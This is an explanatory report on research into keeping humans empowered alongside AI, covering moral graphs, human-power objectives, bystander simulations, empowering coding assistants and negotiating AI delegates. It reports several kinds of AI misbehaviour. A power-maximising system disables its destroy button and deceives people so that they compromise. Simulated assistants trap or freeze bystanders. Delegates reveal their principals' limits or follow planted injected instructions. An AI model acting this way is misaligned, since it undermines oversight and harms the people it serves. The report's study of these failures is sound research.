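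As of October 2026, no independent replication seems to have appeared, nor any results from a model trained on a moral graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 to generate training data and fine-tune an open model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes that kind of project as work in progress.

Researchers have tried other ways to find out what people value. *AI and My Values* (2026) had users assess how well language models extract their values from casual conversations. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes a tougher test, in which people play role-playing games involving moral dilemmas and a language model helps write a moral profile of each player. Researchers then check whether the profile predicts the player's decisions in new scenarios. A moral graph should have to pass a similar test, because someone can feel well represented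 by a flattering card that doesn't predict their decisions.

A model may not act on people's values even when it represents them accurately. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the actions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched its own stated values at a rate of only 0.45, which fell to 0.42 when it reasoned step by step.

### Learning and judging norms

Values cards describe what individuals care about, but much of social life depends on norms. Edelman and colleagues want AI agents to be normatively competent, which means understanding social norms and adapting to them appropriately. As an example of incompetence, they describe an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur the group has reclaimed as part of its identity.

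One method is to learn norms from group behaviour. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan use a Markov game, a mathematical model in which several agents act and each action can change everyone's situation and rewards. They add norms to the model, and the learner looks for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

For example, suppose a delivery robot sees people walking around a lawn instead of taking the direct route across it. It starts with a 1 per cent probability that a rule forbids crossing. It estimates that 20 per cent of people would walk around the lawn if there were no rule, and 90 per cent if there were one. Each person who walks around multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. After three people the probability is about 48 per cent, and after five it is about 95 per cent.

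The calculation assumes that people choose independently. If the grass is muddy, they will all avoid it for the same reason, and the robot will infer a rule that doesn't exist. It could also correctly learn a bad norm. If landlords in a town turn away foreigners, an AI letting agent could learn to do the same.

An AI agent can judge a norm using contractualist reasoning, which looks for rules that the people affected could accept. The agent simulates a negotiation between them or considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The AI moderator might conclude that both the minority and other users could accept a rule against using the slur to attack people, but that a complete ban would be hard to justify to those who use it about themselves. The conclusion depends on whom the agent includes and how accurately it simulates them.

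The type of contractualism also matters for people who are losing influence. Some philosophers base agreement on mutual self-interest, and others on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A company that no longer needs workers gains little from agreeing to support them, so an AI agent that reasons from mutual self-interest might approve of offering them nothing. On the second view, the workers could reasonably reject that arrangement even if they had nothing to bargain with. Edelman and colleagues mention both traditions without choosing between them.

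### Who decides what counts as a value

Edelman and colleagues say that thick models can leave open which values people should hold. But deciding what form a value can take may already require a moral judgment.

In an interview from the trial, a participant said the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. The chatbot eventually gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her faith. The chatbot told her the process was about its interactions with her specifically, which was misleading because the trial was building a shared graph. She repeated the condition twice more, but the card didn't include it.

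The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because it is less ideological. But someone who believes abortion is murder could reasonably object that the process dropped her main point.

They call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. "Abolish slavery" fits that definition. An interviewer might still get a useful card from an abolitionist, perhaps about noticing when somebody is being treated as property, but the card would leave out the demand to change the law. This is awkward because Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that preference orderings can't distinguish from an arbitrary change. The omission is also a serious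 limitation for institutions, which people often try to change through political demands.

The best reply is that no method is neutral. Anyone who measures preferences has to choose which of the endless possible comparisons between options to ask about, and that choice requires some idea of what people value. A thick model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them if they can see the definitions and the interviewer's instructions as well as the finished cards.

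### Manipulating the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method on well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and left malicious participants for later work. An attack could be cheap. If 15 people reject an arrow by 9 votes to 6, four fake participants can create it by making the vote 10 to 9 in favour. If the arrow starts from a high-scoring value, PageRank passes much of that score to the value the attackers want. (The software would also have to show them the right story, but it picks stories that are similar to the participant's own value, which the attackers can invent.)

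Whoever runs the language model has an easier way to influence the results. GPT-4 writes the cards, so a participant may accept a value that the chatbot suggested, a weakness Edelman and colleagues also find in free text. GPT-4 also writes the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. To test this, researchers could show half of the participants the reverse story, about someone who chases every new interest, finishes nothing and learns the value of discipline. If most people in both groups approve of the story they see, the arrows mainly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

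### Whether an institution would use it

Suppose the social media company had a perfect record of what the man in the new city values, and earned 2p for each minute he spent on the app. His usual 50 minutes a day would earn it £1. If the app helped him arrange dinner in 10 minutes instead, the company would earn 20p. Even with the perfect record, it would lose 80 per cent of its income from him by helping him. It might use the record to keep him scrolling, because knowing what he looks for when he is lonely would help it offer him a substitute.

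A better representation of what people value is more useful to an institution that already wants to serve people but relies on a bad measure. For example, a school authority might use test scores only because it has no good way to assess creativity. Competition could also help if enough users would leave for an app that served them better.

Moral graphs help less when people disagree because their interests conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues expect questions about who wins and who loses to produce cycles, where people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. They found only one small cycle in the trial, but they had asked about advice from a chatbot rather than a question with clear winners and losers, such as who should own automated firms. When interests conflict, they suggest using separate models for different groups or another method, such as voting.

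Edelman and colleagues recognise that incentives have to change too, and propose intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much their customers benefit, along with higher taxes on economic activity that harms people or is detached from their wellbeing. An intermediary would need enough customers to make companies accept its terms, and the taxes would need a government that still answers to its voters. So both would be easier to establish before people had lost much of their influence.

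## Giving AI systems human power as their objective

An AI system might not need to know what people value if it protected their ability to get whatever they turned out to want. It wouldn't have to work out whether the man in the new city values friends or videos, as long as it kept both within his reach. Some researchers have therefore proposed human power as an objective for AI systems. This requires defining power in a way that lets a computer calculate it.

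### Counting doors

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced one such definition in 2005 and called it empowerment. In this technical sense, a person's empowerment is the maximum information that her actions can carry about the resulting state of the world:

empowerment = maximum of I(A; S′) over all distributions p(A)

A is her action, S′ is the resulting state, and p(A) is the probability that she takes each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, which is how much learning her action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. The maximum is over every possible way of behaving, including ones she would never adopt.

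Suppose she stands in a hall with four doors to four different rooms. If she picks each door a quarter of the time, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she ends up, and learning which door she opened removes all of it. So her empowerment is 2 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

If somebody locks two of the doors, trying either of them leaves her in the hall. Her four actions now have three results, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. She reaches this maximum by spending a third of her tries on each open door and a third on the locked ones. (If she tried all four doors equally often, the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits.)

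A person in a hall with eight doors to eight empty cellars has 3 bits of empowerment. Most people would rather have a hall with four doors that led to a kitchen, a bedroom, a library and a garden. Empowerment is higher in the hall with the cellars because it depends on how many results the person can tell apart, regardless of what they are worth to her. An AI system that maximised empowerment could therefore give people many choices that matter little to them, such as between brands of washing powder.

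The maximum is also hard to compute, so researchers often use effective empowerment instead, which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves.

### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an alternative that counts goals. Their human power metric measures how well people can attain a wide variety of possible goals. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from explicit axioms. Neither version tries to learn what anyone actually wants, because they think goals change and can't be reliably inferred from behaviour. (Heitzig is also a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, which wants AI systems to represent people's values in detail.)

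A goal is any set of states that somebody might want, such as all those in which she is in the library. The AI system has a model of the world, including how people behave when they pursue each goal. It then calculates the following:

1. **Capability, C.** For each person and goal, C = 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise C = γₕ × the expected value of C one step later, and it is 0 if the goal is out of reach. The discount γₕ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay.
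2. **Individual power, I** = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is the preference for reliable outcomes.
3. **Present power, P** = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over people and ξ is the aversion to inequality between them.
4. **Long-term power, L** = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]. The sum runs over time steps t, starting with t = 0 for now, and E is the average over possible futures. The discount γᵣ sets how much the future counts, η is the aversion to inequality over time, and ρ is the aversion to uncertainty.
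5. **The choice of action.** The AI system takes each action with a probability proportional to (E[2^(−L)])^(−βᵣ), where L belongs to the state that follows the action. A higher βᵣ makes it pick the best action more consistently.

The axioms determine most of this. In step 2, for example, goals that are equally attainable in two situations shouldn't affect which situation gives a person more power, so the formula must add up some function of C. Delaying every goal equally shouldn't affect the comparison either, which narrows the function to a power of C. The preference for reliability makes ζ greater than 1. Power over independent matters should add up, which requires the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose among four rooms and, separately, eight meals has 32 combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The axioms for step 1 leave several formulas open, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge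 that they chose the simplest.

They suggest ζ = 2. Two goals that a person can reach with certainty are then worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals that she can each reach half the time are worth log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Steps 3 and 4 work similarly. For one person with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, and ignoring the discount, one bit now and one bit later scores higher than zero bits now and two bits later. One bit for certain also scores higher than an even chance of zero or two. With ρ = 1, the long-term objective differs from the 2025 version only in its units.

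The metric doesn't solve the problem of the cellars, because eight cellars still give 3 bits if being in each one counts as a goal. Heitzig and Potham recognise that goals with many more variations than others can distort the result. An AI system could give more weight to plausible goals, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The metric does take people's mistakes into account. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to open the door she wants as any particular other door. The table ignores delay and uses ζ = 2:

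| Doors | Chance of the right door | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 2 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 3 bits | 1.34 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 4 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 64 | 13% | 6 bits | 0 bits |

An AI system that maximised empowerment would keep adding doors, while one that maximised the power metric would stop at eight, because 64 doors are worth no more to her than one.

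### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana can reach eight goals for certain and Ben can reach two, so they have 3 bits and 1 bit of power. With ξ = 1, present power is −log₂ (2⁻³ + 2⁻¹) = −log₂ 0.625, or 0.68 bits. An AI system can do nothing, give Ana eight more goals, or give Ben one more. Ben finds the longer list slightly confusing and would reach each of his three goals only 90 per cent of the time, which gives him log₂ (3 × 0.9²) = 1.28 bits. The last column assumes that the effects are permanent and that η and ρ are 1:

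| Action | Ana | Ben | Present power | Chance of choosing it if βᵣ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 21% |
| Eight more goals for Ana | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.83 bits | 35% |
| One more goal for Ben | 3 bits | 1.28 bits | 0.90 bits | 44% |

Ben's one unreliable goal beats Ana's eight. She would need 28 goals in total before helping her did more good.

The AI system picks the best action less than half the time because it maximises only softly. At βᵣ = 50 it would help Ben 91 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham want soft maximisation because any formula will miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised the formula fully might sacrifice those aspects. But soft maximisation can also be dangerous. It gives every available action some chance, so they point out that the AI system would sometimes flip a switch that destroys the world if one were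 available.

Inequality aversion also doesn't guarantee equal shares. Heitzig and Potham show that the AI system would split a sum of money equally if each extra pound added the same number of bits. But if bits grew with the square of the money, it could give everything to one person.

They also wanted the metric to protect a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, no gain to Ana could justify reducing Ben from two goals to one. However, this protection weakens as more people gain. If k other people start with one bit each, it holds against their combined gains only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is 1 when ξ = 1. The AI system would therefore take away Ben's last choice if doing so let two other people each go from two goals to five. Protecting him against the gains of 8 billion people would require ξ to be about 33. One person with one bit would then count as much as 8.6 billion people with two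 bits each.

### Proofs and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how such an AI system would behave in small, fully specified situations. For example, suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and γₕ is 0.99. If the AI system obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm first, her capability rises to 0.96, and a second confirmation would cost more in delay than it saved in mistakes. So it asks once and then obeys. (The 2025 calculation gave two confirmations because it didn't discount the final, successful round.)

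The AI system would also make binding promises when it could. For example, if a robot that can make tea or coffee has two unlabelled buttons, a person who wants tea can only guess which to press. Once the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, she can reliably get either drink. This increases her power without the robot having to guess what she wants.

These proofs assume a single person and a correct model of how she behaves. They show what the formulas imply, but not whether a real AI system could learn to follow them.

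Heitzig and Potham tested the learning part in a small gridworld, a simulated grid of squares. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This is encouraging, but the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the objective settles conflicts between people.

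### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of simulations to study conflicts that arise when an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. The team generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached theirs.

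The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when maximising empowerment | Bystander disempowered when inferring goals |
|---|---|---|
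| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

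The objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that she moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze her. She was actually heading for her own goals, so the lowest rate in the table may be partly due to that false assumption.

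Their theorem gives a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more harmful actions than the random one, and each reduces her long-run empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. Together they take away at least 2 bits, so if she gains at most 1.5 bits from everything else, she loses overall. The theorem doesn't predict how often this will happen. The percentages count any fall in empowerment, so they don't show how much bystanders lost. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have freed the trapped bystander by accident.

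Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased her empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's metric has the same conflict. Somebody has to settle it by choosing ξ, and Ana and Ben would probably choose different values.

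### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

Empower, a training method from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to language models. It is meant to fix a common problem with coding assistants, which often write a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. An assistant trained this way should complete the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

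The method needs only existing text and no human ratings. It cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following tokens are (a token is a word or part of one). It then selects the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that continuation and stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.92 after three tokens and 0.46 after four, so the assistant learns to write only the first three.

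Predictability limits empowerment because a programmer's next token can't carry more information about the finished program than there is uncertainty about the token itself. Predictable text therefore gives her little influence over the result, and she loses little by letting the assistant write it. But some choices that are hard to predict, such as whether she calls a variable "total" or "sum", also make almost no difference. And predictable text can matter a great deal. If nine programmers in ten let a program delete old records without asking, the assistant may write the same code for the tenth, who wanted to keep them.

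Although the method is meant for human text, a language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the programs in the main experiment. It attempted one solution to each of 4,138 programming problems, and the researchers didn't remove the wrong ones. The same model then simulated the programmer in the tests, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding up to ten tokens per turn. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B in place of Gemma.

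They compared Empower with assistants trained to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30, and with untrained assistants, with and without a length limit. The table gives the share of 554 test problems that the simulated programmer solved:

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma | 17.6% | 7.0% |
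| Qwen3-14B | Gemma | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best every time, though its lead in the fourth row is within the margin of error. Its gains over the best baseline range from 10 to 151 per cent. In their abstract, Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192 per cent over a trained baseline, but their detailed results show a gain of about that size for only one of the three assistants.

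Eighteen people also tried the method. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with Empower and 15 with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, in random order and without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015, or about 0.03 in a two-sided test). They accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's. They later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the other assistant. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but a majority that small could easily be due to chance.

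These results are good evidence that people preferred this assistant, but weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other assistant made about 333, averaging 82. People may have liked being interrupted less. A baseline with equally short and infrequent suggestions would test this. The version tested with people also had a much looser threshold than the simulated one, about 6 per cent instead of 80, so it completed a lot of text that was far from obvious.

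The experiments used competitive programming problems and measured nothing outside the editor, such as a programmer's influence over her employer.

### People who want fewer choices

Some people want fewer options. Suppose a gambler asks an AI system to ban her permanently from every casino. She can reach 100 goals now, and the ban would remove ten of them. If she can reach each available goal reliably, the ban reduces her power from 6.64 to 6.49 bits, so the AI system has a reason to refuse.

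The result changes if the casinos keep her from reaching her other goals. If she succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the casinos open and 95 per cent with the ban, her power rises from log₂ (100 × 0.8²) = 6 bits to log₂ (90 × 0.95²) = 6.34 bits. So whether she gets her ban depends on how the AI system models her self-control. For someone who makes no mistakes and wants fewer options, such as a nun taking permanent vows, no rise in success rate offsets the loss of options, so her power falls.

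Heitzig and Potham analyse a more extreme case, a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. If she has 100 units of power when awake and γᵣ = 0.99, the AI system gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below roughly one in a million. It would therefore give the pill almost exclusively to people who don't want it. This is probably the right policy for a coma pill, but the gambler and the nun could reasonably object to the same policy in their cases.

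### An AI system that keeps most of the switches

An AI system could also gain a lot of power for itself while increasing everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls one part of the world. People can read the labels on some switches, but only the robot can read the rest. The robot gives people the switches they can read, keeps the others because handing over switches that nobody can use would waste time, and opens the next box.

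Suppose each box contains ten switches and people can read the labels on three of them. After ten boxes, the person controls 30 switches and the robot 70. Human power has risen by 3 bits with every box, so the objective has worked as intended. But the person controls only 30 per cent of the switches, which is relative disempowerment if the other 70 matter. The robot normally leaves its own switches alone, but it flips them if the next box won't open otherwise.

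Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since the person's power grows too. The problem is much smaller if the robot always keeps to its objective. But the metric assumes that it will, so the robot's control of 70 switches looks harmless even though somebody could later hack it or change its instructions. They suggest making the AI system assume a small chance that it will break down or start to minimise human power, which would give it a reason to leave people less dependent on it.

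The same objective affects whether people can remove the AI system. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the system's help and 90 without it, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that she pauses it and a 1 per cent chance that she destroys it. In Heitzig and Potham's calculation, the system keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would put the extra 10 goals permanently out of her reach. Such a system could likewise stop an institution from going back to human staff.

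### When the AI system is wrong about people

An AI system that misjudges how well people choose can offer them too many options or too few. The person in the hall with eight doors was nine times as likely to open the right door as any particular wrong one. If the AI system thinks she is 33 times as likely, it will overwhelm her with 32 doors and calculate that she has 3.1 bits of power, when she really has 0.7. If it thinks she is only three times as likely, it will paternalistically offer her two doors, and she will again have 0.7 bits instead of the 1.34 she could have had. Neither mistake shows up in the AI system's own calculations.

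Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a model that overestimates how much people can do. This error, which they compare to wishful thinking, would make the AI system's task look easier. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

Even a correct model can lead the AI system to deceive people. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people each decide whether to compromise or hold out. If both compromise, each reaches their goal three times in four. If one holds out, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in three. If both hold out, each succeeds one time in six. Anyone who expects the other to hold out does better by compromising. The AI system therefore convinces each person that the other will hold out, and both compromise. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises present power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits.

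Both people do better on average but now have false beliefs, which *Who's in Charge?* counts as situational disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the AI system for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its model predicts. The penalty would have to outweigh the gain from deception.

### From a grid to an economy

A computer can consider every state of a grid of 25 squares, but an economy described by just 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and any set of them could be somebody's goal. The AI system would therefore have to estimate power from samples, using a learned model of the world. Heitzig and Potham expect the first stage of their learning method, which models human behaviour, to work reliably. They are less certain about the second, because the AI system's behaviour affects what people can attain, which affects how the system should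 behave.

More computing power wouldn't solve the problem that people exercise much of their influence together. Suppose the five-member planning committee votes on whether to build a library or a clinic. The metric averages over the other members' possible goals, so their votes are like coin tosses. Whichever building a member wants, she needs at least two of the other four to agree, which happens 11 times in 16. Her power is log₂ (2 × (11/16)²) = −0.08 bits.

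If an AI system cancels the vote and announces that it will build the library, a member's capability is 1 for the library and 0 for the clinic, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By this formula, the members have slightly more power than if they had voted. In an electorate of a million, cancelling the vote would increase each voter's power by almost a full bit. This happens because the metric rewards reliable outcomes and is calculated for each voter separately. With ζ reduced from 2 to 1.8, the metric would favor holding the committee's vote but would still favor cancelling the election.

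Heitzig and Potham mention that the metric could also measure the power of groups. Any three committee members can get whichever building they agree on, so a group measure would count cancelling the vote as a loss of power, much as a count of decisive coalitions would. But the number of possible groups among a million voters has about 300,000 digits, so someone would have to decide which groups to include. Heitzig and Potham also expect disputes at this scale over who counts as a person and how to treat future populations.

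Finally, somebody would have to want such an AI system. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the joint objective made the assistant worse for its user, so such an assistant could be hard to sell, just as it could be hard to sell a bank an agent that refuses to stall the bank's customers.

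## AI delegates that bargain and act for people

A bank has little reason to buy an agent that protects its customers, but the customers could have AI delegates, which are agents authorised to negotiate, decide or act for them. When the bank's agent asks for a fourth document, a customer who is short of time might give up, but a delegate can send the document within seconds, quote the bank's own rules and file a complaint.

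Delegates are meant to let people keep pace with AI-run organisations, which could make thousands of offers in the time a person takes to read one. Raymond D, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks perfectly frictionless trade, for example through aligned delegates, would greatly weaken many of the dynamics behind the largest AI risks, "but not all of them" (*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, 2025).

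### Delegates, advisers and sales agents

An adviser recommends something and the person decides. If an airline cancels a flight, an adviser tells the passenger that she is owed compensation and drafts the claim. A delegate files the claim and accepts or rejects the airline's offer for her. The airline's own agent may seem just as helpful, but it acts for the airline and might give her a voucher worth half what she is owed.

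People seem to prefer AI advisers to AI delegates. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game, players could ask an adviser to suggest moves. In another, a coach commented on moves they had planned, and in the third, a delegate made moves for them that they could not veto. All three assistants used the same AI model. Afterwards, 44 per cent said they would choose the adviser again, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent none of them.

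Groups with access to the delegate did best, though the evidence is weak. They achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI, which had achieved 54 per cent in an earlier experiment. The abstract calls this increase significant, but it isn't significant after the paper's own correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Access to the adviser made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people ignored good suggestions or changed them into cautious trades, such as one-for-one chip swaps. Players also had to wait about ten seconds of a 60-second turn for a suggestion, which left them less time to consider it.

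If the result holds up, people who keep the veto they like will get worse deals than people who give it up.

### What a faithful delegate does

Delegation fidelity is how well a delegate serves the interests of its principal (the person it acts for), acts only within their limits and consent, and protects their privacy. A delegate might, for example, negotiate with a landlord's agent to recover a tenant's £1,000 deposit.

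- **Mandate:** The delegate may accept £900 or more by itself. It must ask her about offers between £700 and £900, and must never accept less than £700.
- **Consent:** It may share photos of the clean flat, but has to ask before sending her bank statement.
- **Privacy:** It doesn't reveal that she needs the money by Friday, or that she would take £700.
- **Evidence:** It uses the photos to support her claim, and keeps a record of every offer and message so that she can check what it did.

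The record matters because an £850 settlement looks like a success even if the delegate sent the bank statement to get it or accepted it without asking her.

### A bargain over noise

Delegates could also make deals that are currently too much trouble to arrange. The Coase theorem is about harms that people impose on others without paying for them. As *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) summarises it, the people affected can negotiate an efficient solution among themselves if property rights are well defined and transaction costs are low. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) adds formal conditions, including that everyone is rational and knows what the outcome is worth to the others.

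Suppose a firm has the right to run a noisy machine, which earns it £100 a week. Each of fifty residents would pay up to £3 a week for quiet:

| | Bargaining costs £2 per resident | Bargaining costs £0.10 per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Value of quiet to residents | £150 | £150 |
| Firm's loss from stopping | £100 | £100 |
| Total bargaining costs | £100 | £5 |
| Surplus from a deal | −£50 | £45 |

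If arranging the deal costs £2 per resident, the total is more than the £50 the deal is worth, so the noise continues. At 10p per resident, a deal makes everyone better off. For example, if each resident pays the firm £2.40, the firm gains £20 and each resident gains 50p.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal delegates that make such deals constantly. A delivery van might pay a small fee to enter a street where a child with asthma lives, or take another route if that is cheaper. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests that agents could let individual artists and writers negotiate payment from AI developers that use their work.

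Low costs don't remove every obstacle. A resident who refuses to pay still gets the quiet, because the other 49 can raise £117.60 without her. If enough residents try this, there is no deal. The opposite problem arises when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, since any of them can hold out for a very high price. Krier proposes that the homeowners privately state the least they would accept and let software combine the answers into one offer. He says they would gain nothing by exaggerating because everyone would receive the same price, but they could still gain a little. If the software adds up fifty answers and splits the money equally, a homeowner who asks for £25 too much gets an extra 50p if the developer still agrees. Krier's other remedy, a regular tax on the price each person claims, would make exaggeration more expensive.

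Now suppose the residents lose their jobs and have no money. They suffer from the noise as much as before, but they can't pay the firm £100, so the machine keeps running even if bargaining is free. A better delegate wouldn't help, because the residents have nothing to offer. Before the firm automated, some of them might have worked there and could have threatened to quit.

The residents would do better if they started with a right to quiet, because the firm would have to buy it from them. While they had money, they would want at least £150 in total to give it up. The firm would pay no more than £100, so the street would stay quiet. Without money, they might each accept £1.50, and the firm would pay £75 in total and turn the machine on.

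Krier recognises this problem and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which he leaves to democratic politics. He also wants some questions settled by equal votes rather than by willingness to pay. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that Coase's theorem alone doesn't address whether the distribution is fair. So people with nothing to trade depend on a government that still responds to them, and gradual disempowerment could make governments less responsive.

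Easy bargaining can also fail between firms that have plenty of money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that reduce spending on one another's products when they replace workers. Suppose ten firms share a market, and replacing one worker saves a firm £40 but costs the ten firms £50 in lost sales, or £5 each. The firm gains £35, while the ten together lose £10. If they all promise to stop, each can still gain £35 per worker by breaking the promise, whatever the others do. The paper concludes that no voluntary agreement would enforce itself. The firms' delegates could write a contract in seconds, but a court would have to enforce it, and a competition authority might treat it as a cartel.

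### Testing delegates against a hard bargainer

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether AI models keep to a principal's instructions while they negotiate. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Each comes in seven versions, one with a cooperative opponent and six with an opponent that uses a particular tactic, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. A simulated principal answers the delegate's questions and sometimes sets a stricter limit halfway through the negotiation. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the delegate should walk away.

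The opponent's offers follow a fixed program. If the delegate reveals the lowest amount its principal would accept, the opponent offers exactly that and refuses to move. A delegate succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without accepting too little, exceeding its authority or revealing something confidential. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 1,435 of the scenarios. These are some of the results, with a simple rule-based program for comparison:

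| Delegate | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit | Followed a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (best model) | 75% | 82% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B (among the worst) | 6% | 44% | 80% | 40% |

The last column covers only scenarios where the opponent's message contained an instruction aimed at AI agents, such as a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number. This tactic was the most damaging, lowering average faithful success by 12 percentage points. False urgency and invented legal limits made almost no difference.

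Across all models, 48 per cent of the deals involved at least one breach. Models that reached more deals were generally more faithful, but a user can't tell from a deal alone whether her delegate behaved properly.

Revealing the limit lowered the settlement. The rule-based program normally got 70 per cent of the possible gain above the limit, but got none after Liu added one sentence that disclosed the limit. If the tenant's landlord would pay at most £950, that sentence would reduce her settlement from £875 to £700. Even the best model made this mistake. It asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would make a formal complaint if she got less than $145, and she got $145.

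Attempts to fix one of the weaker models mostly failed. A checklist of duties made no clear difference, and stricter instructions reduced breaches mainly by cutting the deal rate from 59 to 26 per cent. A separate program blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop disclosures because it didn't read messages.

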